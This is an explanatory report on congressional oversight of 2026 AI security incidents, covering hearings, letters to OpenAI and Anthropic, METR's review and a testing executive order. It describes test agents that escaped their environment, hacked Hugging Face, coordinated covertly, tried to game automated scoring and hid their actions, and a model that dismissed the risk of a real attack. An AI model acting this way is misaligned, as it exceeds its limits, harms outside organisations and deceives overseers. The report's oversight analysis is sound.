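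He wanted Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, a permanent basis in law, improve channels for sharing information about attacks, and continue limiting China's access to advanced chips. Hansen supported renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats. Coates wanted software sellers to disclose which AI models their products use. Zervigon, whose company's business is encryption that quantum computers can't break, asked for money to install it.

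Members spent much of their time on other subjects. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, criticised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which was relevant because chips affect how quickly China can build its own hacking models. Thanedar then moved on to immigration, and three members asked about data centres or the electricity they use. No member asked what Graham's team had found in models that Anthropic hadn't released.

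Graham came close to raising the subject of unreleased models himself when he said he feared the day models would do things too sophisticated for the best human experts to understand. Anthropic announced Mythos less than four months later. If the committee had asked about unreleased models, he might have refused to discuss them in public, but the committee would have learned from his refusal what to ask about in private.

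### A letter about the backlog

On the day of Anthropic's demonstration in May, 35 House members wrote about the patching problem to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the group. They warned of a large increase in AI-generated vulnerability reports and cited Anthropic's 99% figure, according to MeriTalk.

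The members asked Cairncross to work with CISA, CAISI and other agencies on a plan for dealing with AI-discovered vulnerabilities. It would set out how to receive large numbers of reports, check them, remove duplicates and decide which to handle first. It would also help software makers and volunteers with fixes, and help operators of critical infrastructure install them. The members wanted rules on which discoveries to publish, which to share only with trusted defenders and which to keep inside government.

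They also made requests about the AI companies. They proposed a voluntary scheme to give vetted defenders early access to advanced models, and a formal process for spotting sudden jumps in what models can do. They asked for contingency plans in case someone stole a model, and for advice on any laws that prevented companies and agencies from cooperating.

The members asked for a staff briefing by 12 June and a written reply by 27 June. No reply appears to be public, though Cairncross's office may have briefed their staff privately. An executive order that the President signed on 2 June overlapped with the letter by creating a voluntary framework for early government access to models, but it wasn't a reply to the members' questions. A committee could still ask Cairncross the same questions at a hearing, where he would find it harder to hide the lack of a plan.

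### June 2026: Mythos without Anthropic

Andy Ogles had planned a hearing on Mythos, but his cybersecurity subcommittee instead held a broader one on AI security on 4 June. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript as *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Nobody from Anthropic testified. The witnesses were Sandra Joyce of Google, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil-liberties group), Chris Meserole and Jack Cable. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Cable heads Corridor, which sells tools for making AI-written code more secure.

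Cable told the committee that only 6% of the about 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported were fixed, and concluded, "We won't be able to patch our way out of this." He took the figure from Anthropic's public dashboard, so the committee could have found it without a hearing.

Cable's written statement, which the committee published with Joyce's in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), contains evidence that complicates his conclusion. Mozilla had released fixes for 271 Firefox flaws that it credited to Mythos, almost three times the 97 patches behind Cable's 6%. The dashboard therefore evidently doesn't count everything Mythos has helped to fix. A well-staffed software maker can apparently deal with hundreds of reports. The makers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, reported only one new flaw from Mythos.

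This evidence supports Cable's main request better than it supports his claim about patching. He asked Congress to create a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to maintain important open-source software and rewrite its weakest parts. He also wanted federal agencies and contractors to use AI coding tools with safeguards that prevent common flaws. Corridor sells such safeguards, but fewer new flaws would mean less work for maintainers.

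Joyce testified that Google had caught criminals who used AI to help find a zero-day vulnerability and turn it into a working exploit. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw first. It was the only confirmed case of its kind that Google had seen. Joyce said the criminals didn't have access to the newest models. They had used an existing model with a harness, software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a task, so restricting access to Mythos wouldn't have stopped them.

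Meserole argued that Mythos shouldn't have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score about 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Mythos later scored 93%. The comparison is useful but limited, because the test measures programming ability and scores were already close to the maximum, so a large improvement in hacking might barely change them. Meserole also cited earlier AI systems that had found real zero-days, which is better evidence for a trend.

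Some rivals train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Meserole told the committee that his group's six member companies had not even discussed how to stop this, because they were worried about breaking antitrust law. He asked for clearer guidance, and Ogles invited the witnesses to send proposals.

### The questions nobody answered in June

Magaziner credited Anthropic with warning the government and software companies before releasing Mythos widely, then asked what would have happened if it hadn't. He also asked whether the government's new system for vetting models should be mandatory, and Cable preferred a voluntary one. When Magaziner asked what would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to the highest bidder, Cable replied that freely available models were only a few months behind, which didn't answer the question.

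Joyce and Meserole didn't say whether vetting should be mandatory. If it were, Google would have to submit its models. Joyce told the hearing more than once that AI was too important not to regulate well, but she didn't name a rule she would support. When Magaziner later asked which agency should do the vetting, Meserole praised CAISI's expertise but didn't say it should be in charge.

Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI security system wrongly shut down a city's water supply. Guariglia said he didn't know. He specialises in surveillance, so his answer doesn't show that the law has a gap. The subcommittee would need to ask a liability lawyer.

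China came up in five of the nine rounds of questions. Ramirez and Ogles also asked about Section 702, a surveillance law due to expire the following week. It allows the government to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. Guariglia wanted Congress to require a warrant before agents search that data for Americans. The law firm Pillsbury noted that members of both parties were worried about AI, but Republicans stressed competition with China while Democrats stressed privacy and mandatory safeguards.

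Guariglia also warned that the government could keep flaws found through early access to AI models secret and use them for spying, instead of having them patched. Intelligence agencies sometimes do this with zero-days, which leaves everyone else exposed. He raised the concern again at the end, but no member asked him how Congress could check whether this was happening.

No one asked why 94% of the flaws covered by Cable's figure remained unfixed. An Anthropic witness could have told members how many reports were waiting for review, how many maintainers hadn't replied, and whether the company would pay for more help. The majority's summary, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2026), opened with the need for American leadership in AI. It quoted Cable on Chinese models and local governments but left out his patching figure.

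### The hearing on 10 December 2026

As of 5 December, the same subcommittee planned to hold another hearing on the subject on 10 December. The House Committee on Homeland Security's notice, *Not If, But When*, lists frontier AI, encryption risks and the country's readiness for a major incident as the topics.

None of the four announced witnesses works for a frontier AI developer. Rob Lee runs Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, and Tatyana Bolton leads a coalition concerned with the same kind of equipment. They should be able to explain why a power station can't always install a patch as soon as it comes out. The other two are Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute.

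This panel could tell members a good deal about the last step, getting fixes installed, which the earlier hearings covered only briefly. It is less suited to questions about what the newest models can do to encryption. Unless the subcommittee adds a witness from one of the companies, no witness can testify from direct knowledge about what an unreleased model has found or whom its developer has told.

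## What could Congress find out after AI agents hacked outside companies?

An unreleased model did most of the hacking in the AI incident that Congress asked about most in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as AI agents, which take actions on computers over many steps, in a test environment meant to stay off the internet. Without being asked to, some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

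### The July incidents

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's 26 August technical report. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outsider, probably an autonomous AI agent, had broken in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

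On 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) made the scale clearer. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

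Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete using the flaw OpenAI had told them to exploit. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scoring system instead, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also tried to hide some of what they had done.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July disclosed three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Stanciuc reported that one of these intrusions reached 15 real systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, for leaving the test environment connected to the internet. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had also breached another company's systems, and Irregular attributed that incident to the same kind of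 mistake.

Three intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the model had no internet access in most of those runs, the rate among the rest must be higher. To calculate that rate, a committee would need to know how many runs had internet access.

### Forty questions from House Democrats

Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez made the first formal request to OpenAI, asking for a briefing in a bipartisan letter dated 31 July (posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They also worried that safeguards on AI models can prevent defenders from using them to investigate an attack. It isn't clear from public accounts whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

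On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led three more letters, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Speaker Mike Johnson. The OpenAI letter, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), has 23 numbered questions and 29 signatures. The Anthropic letter has 17 questions and 22 signatures. Press accounts differ on these numbers because some combine the letters. The figure of 23 questions that some give for both companies covers only OpenAI. In the third letter, which has 19 signatures, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Johnson to schedule open hearings where the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. Altogether, 31 House Democrats signed at least one letter.

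| Date | From | To | Request | Deadline | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez | OpenAI | A briefing | None given | None found |
| 10 August | Casar and 28 others | OpenAI | 23 questions and the logs | 24 August | 31 August |
| 10 August | Casar and 21 others | Anthropic | 17 questions and the logs | 24 August | 24 August |
| 10 August | Casar and 18 others | Speaker Johnson | Open hearings | "Immediately" | None found |
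| 2 September | Casar | OpenAI and Anthropic | Full answers | 15 September | None found |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | OpenAI | 7 questions | 24 September | None found |
| 9 September | Hawley | OpenAI | 16 questions and many documents | 1 October | None found |

The August questions were better than many that members had asked at hearings. They covered how often in the past year each company's models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had reported to anyone. A company can answer with two numbers, which investigators can later check.

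The members also asked Anthropic a technically sharp question, evidently informed by the company's own research. Anthropic had called its incidents operational failures because the models wrongly believed that their internet access was simulated. It seemed to have based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, but its research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way, such as by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the tests with one detail changed.

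Other questions were weaker. Casar's group wanted both companies to promise guardrails that would guarantee the hacks never happened again, but no engineer can honestly promise that about any complicated system.

### What the companies sent back

Anthropic replied on the deadline and OpenAI replied a week late. Rep. Casar posted both replies with his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), so the public can compare the answers with the questions, which it can't do for the spring briefings. Casar called both replies "insufficient". Neither company had released its logs.

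OpenAI mostly referred members to already public material, including its conference talk, METR's review and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited. In his second letter to the company, Casar (2026) listed nine subjects he still wanted answers on. OpenAI hadn't told him how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had informed law enforcement or any government agency about the incident. It also hadn't addressed a Reuters report that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

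Casar overstated one of his complaints when he wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did let them continue after the first alert, but after the second it took the affected service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and added restrictions before it resumed testing on 7 July. Agents still found a new way around the restrictions within about a day.

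Anthropic's reply said more about its models' written reasoning. The company said that Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos, had correctly recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This fits Anthropic's account of a mistaken belief, but it also means that the model recognised the risk of a real attack and found a reason to dismiss it.

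Anthropic said it had run follow-up experiments to test that belief, but Casar (2026) complained that it said very little about the results. He also wanted to know which period, models and kinds of test Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented all three intrusions. Casar replied, correctly, that outsiders couldn't check this without the logs.

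### Two senators with different evidence

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had refused to attend Schumer's first AI forum, opened an investigation on 9 September as chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". MeriTalk reported that he also wanted source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements governing METR's work.

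Those agreements were worth requesting because they would show what OpenAI had ruled out before the reviewers arrived, and a committee could read them without technical training.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Neither a reply to Hawley's questions nor a subpoena appears to be public. A subpoena would normally have required a vote or the consent of the subcommittee's ranking member, Andy Kim of New Jersey. Kim also wanted faster action on AI, so Hawley had a reasonable chance of getting his consent.

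Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman separately on the same day. He had evidence from outside researchers, not from OpenAI or its invited reviewers. The researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In the letter, published by Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), he asked how the company had missed these posts, which other sites its agents had used, and when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

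Blumenthal also quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. His letter asked for a full list of such incidents, but OpenAI could ignore the request or decide for itself what counted as an incident, so the letter alone couldn't verify the employee's claim.

### The Senate hearing on 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing one day before his deadline for the documents, so senators probably had to question the witnesses without the documents. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The official hearing page doesn't list anyone else from OpenAI as a witness (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *Rogue AI*), and press accounts don't mention one.

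Chris Painter, METR's president, was the witness closest to the evidence. He told senators that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests. According to Liu, Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas the figure in METR's review was tens of thousands. The difference affects how common the behaviour looks, because 12% of the agents used the main message board if OpenAI launched 10,000, but only 3% did if it launched 40,000. The subcommittee could settle the number with one written question.

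Painter could explain what the agents had done, but METR had not investigated how OpenAI's staff responded. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Marius Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly understand. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully follow. If such reasoning becomes normal, a future committee could obtain every log of an incident and still not know why the agents acted as they did. Hobbhahn said researchers had no reliable technical solution.

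Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warned of companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors. He had left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, so he had no inside knowledge of the July incident either.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that victims might already be able to sue an AI developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences usually require a person who intended to break in. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability when agents hurt people or damage critical infrastructure, and Hawley liked the idea. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage even if it took reasonable care.

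Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described a human attacker's attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the equipment network and tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His evidence was useful for anyone who runs a water system, but it had little to do with agents that escape from a test.

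Senators also argued about whether tighter rules would let China catch up. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China wouldn't pause if America did. Gallego doubted that China, which heavily restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### New rules or existing law?

Two House Oversight subcommittees took up the same incidents at a hearing on 2 December. The House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) lists the hearing for both the cybersecurity and economic growth panels. The witnesses named in press accounts came from policy groups and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and none worked for a frontier AI developer.

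Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who had co-hosted the April roundtable, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He pointed to laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreed that enforcement should come first. He said the hacks could be traced to human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* identifies the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices as the agency's main enforcement tool.

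Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, wanted Congress to require tests before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology was worried that the government might get only a very narrow view of what was happening to private companies, because CISA hasn't yet put a cyber-incident reporting law into effect.

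The main federal hacking law fits these incidents poorly. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, CyberScoop, 2026) explained that the law requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Negligence law and the FTC's powers fit better because they can apply to a company that was careless.

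But Chilson's approach depends on evidence that Congress and the public don't have. To decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care, a regulator or court would need to know what its staff had seen before 8 July and why they resumed testing. Without a reporting requirement, investigators also have to find out that an incident happened. Existing law may be good enough to punish a careless company but do little to help investigators find one. Chilson did not rule out a new legal duty to reduce grave risks if current law proved too weak.

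Democrats at the hearing promised to open investigations in January, when the new Congress begins. Most House chairs could then subpoena OpenAI's records without the minority's help. Maxwell Frost said companies that had left gaps in their own security couldn't blame powerful models.

Congress can also get a busy chief executive to talk if it tries hard enough. Altman had declined to appear before Hawley's subcommittee for an afternoon, but according to White, two House committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang for 12 hours about national security concerns shortly before the hearing.

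### Where did the facts come from?

Stanciuc's claim in August that the companies involved had disclosed every incident themselves, and that no regulator had caught any, is nearly right. But Hugging Face, the victim, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility. AISI, Britain's government testing body, also reported on 4 August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real accounts and people during its own tests.

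| Fact | Main public source | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had probably broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | Victim |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI, 21 July | Company disclosure |
| OpenAI didn't notice for about a week | Reuters, late July | Press, from unnamed sources |
| Claude models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July | Company disclosure |
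| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | METR, 26 August | Outside review by invitation |
| OpenAI staff had seen related activity since late May | OpenAI, 26 August | Company disclosure |
| Agents left nearly 20,000 posts on a German website | Outside researchers, by early September | Independent research |
| Someone disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Reuters | Press; OpenAI hadn't confirmed or denied it by September |
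| The companies left many written questions unanswered | Casar, 2 September | Congress |
| Altman declined to testify | Hawley, 30 September | Congress |

Almost everything known about the attacks came from the companies, the victims, outside researchers or reporters. Congress itself mostly revealed how the companies responded to it. Anthropic did give some further details in response to the August letters, and future investigators can start from the lists of unanswered questions.

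Press reports are useful partly because a company can't choose what its employees tell a journalist. They also contain mistakes. Johnson's article, for example, said Anthropic's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents were OpenAI's. Anyone building a timeline for a committee should check each claim against the original documents.

### What METR could and couldn't examine

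METR's review is the best outside evidence about the incident. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and the researchers traced messages on the board to the agents that posted them. When they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more. The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

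OpenAI still decided what the review would cover and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which probably explains why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Blumenthal described access to a single week. The limits excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs.

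OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said it had marked every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is fairly reassuring about what the researchers saw, but it doesn't cover records they never received. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30.

METR's researchers couldn't query or rerun the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it stopped METR from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

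There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that the agents had made errors, sometimes adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and might have lied without anyone noticing. METR's conclusions about scale are probably sound because they rest on large sets of messages that the researchers could cross-check, but anecdotes about what individual agents thought deserve more caution.

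METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers in. They said this had affected some judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A committee with subpoena power doesn't rely on invitations, so it could criticize one company without risking its access to others.

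### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI's report contains several possible answers to when the company knew. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required.

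A second alert followed on 5 July, after the agents knocked the service offline. This time OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

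Hawley wrote that OpenAI "knew" its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. At least some employees knew on 27 June that something was wrong and let the test continue, but METR didn't investigate whether anyone understood that the agents might attack another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the alerts as signs that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on. That seems fair for the company as a whole, though an employee who raised the alarm would bear much less responsibility than a manager who ignored it.

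Voluntary answers are unlikely to settle what the company's staff knew, because the company has a strong legal interest in how it describes that. A committee would want the incident tickets from 27 June and 5 July, the messages about them, and any record of the decision to restart testing. It could then question the on-call staff and their managers separately in depositions. To take an invented example, if an engineer had written "we should stop this" and a manager had replied "keep going", the committee would learn more from that exchange than from another technical report.

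A committee could also start with a friendly subpoena to METR, which might produce METR's private report, including the reasoning excerpts that OpenAI kept out of the public version. For the Anthropic and Meta incidents, it could start with Irregular, which ran the tests and should know what its systems recorded. In either case, the AI company might sue to block the subpoena.

Congress won't be able to recover everything by compelling disclosure. Some transcripts lack small parts of what the agents did, and OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct the exact time of every action within the limits of the review. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general have demanded that the company preserve all its records of the incident, according to Stanciuc. This is useful because an investigation that begins in January will depend on the records that still exist then.

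### Regulators and courts

The FTC has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, as it confirmed in mid-October. Its inquiry began in the summer, and it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

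The FTC can therefore get evidence that companies didn't give Casar. But its inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, so its lawyers may care more about what OpenAI told customers than about who restarted a test. The FTC normally keeps the material confidential, but the law that protects it, 15 U.S.C. 57b-2, doesn't prevent the agency from sharing it with a congressional committee. The agency must notify the company before sharing anything the company marked confidential. A committee chair could ask the FTC for the relevant documents without first fighting OpenAI over a subpoena.

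California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). To prove that, the state's lawyers will want to know what OpenAI had seen before July, so the warnings in May and June should matter a great deal. If the case goes ahead, they can demand documents and question employees under oath.

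A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had filed its own suit in California on 29 September. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. According to Liu, OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

Lawsuits can produce better evidence than a hearing, because lawyers can spend months reading documents and can question a witness again after an evasive answer. But lawsuits are slow, and a judge may dismiss a case early or keep commercially sensitive records sealed. If OpenAI settles before trial, the public might never see the messages its staff sent on 27 June.

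## Who in government tests these models, and what does Congress see?

Several executive agencies can examine a model before it does damage that could lead to a lawsuit, sometimes even before the company releases it. Congress could learn a good deal from these agencies without having to trust the company.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examines models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and has no power to block a release. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks, so it wants to use models that can hack and needs to know what an enemy could do with them. CISA protects civilian agencies and helps the owners of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It would mainly use a model like Mythos to find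 flaws before attackers do.

### Who had access to Mythos?

According to CyberScoop, the NSA was using Mythos in mid-May and CISA reportedly wasn't. The Pentagon also said it was using Mythos to look for flaws, although it had blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier.

CAISI's access is harder to establish. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. At the end of June, Meta was the only major American developer without a voluntary sharing agreement, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Public accounts don't make clear how thoroughly CAISI tested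 Mythos or what it found.

Officials were also arguing about who should do the testing. The Washington Post reported a "turf battle" in May, and intelligence agencies wanted a larger role, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The NSA employs expert hackers and can try a model on real classified networks, which no standards office can do. CAISI can publish its work more easily, as it did in September 2025 with an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to get early access. That is a good argument for giving the NSA a copy, but it doesn't settle who should decide whether a model is dangerous.

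### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump settled much of that argument in the NSA's favour when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks.

| Task | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of military and other national security systems | Secretary of War; Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
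| Issue binding directives to protect civilian agencies, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get AI tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and prioritises patches | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
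| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Create a classified benchmark and a voluntary testing framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The clearinghouse covers some of what 35 House members requested in their May letter about the patching backlog. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it relies on existing criminal laws.

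Testing starts with a classified benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability. Agencies set a threshold, and a model that scores above it becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and others. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

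The executive order doesn't name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role through NIST's director, which was added late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't mention Congress, so it doesn't require any agency to send a committee the benchmark, the results or even a list of models.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days could still say it had taken part. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations for a release. He may be right that the review adds little time for them, and 30 days could also be long enough for the testers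 if their tests are ready. AISI spent months building its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on it took less than a day.

Sacks also wrote that the order should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability and not "incremental version numbers", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That distinction could be a mistake, because GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like an incremental version of GPT-6 Astra but cut the median time to take over AISI's network by nearly two-thirds. Sacks's reading isn't binding, since the NSA's director makes the decision, and only people with access to the threshold know whether it matches his reading.

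### A framework that few people can read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before that meeting. The tportal article *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays Axios in Croatian, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The Semafor and tportal reports could both be true if officials changed the draft and didn't show the companies the final version.

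The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House wouldn't necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. The criteria would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. By mid-August the White House had decided not to publish the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

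CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that neither the government nor the companies yet had to release results or say whether a company had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman said so. He called the process "productive", the same uninformative word an anonymous source used for Anthropic's closed briefing in May.

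There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding how long reviews last, who picks the trusted partners, or what happens when testers find something alarming. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. Early access could be worth a lot of money to a security company, so Congress has an ordinary reason to ask how officials choose.

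### How voluntary is it?

The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence for AI models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under a different law.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity work. Lutnick didn't explain his reasons in the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

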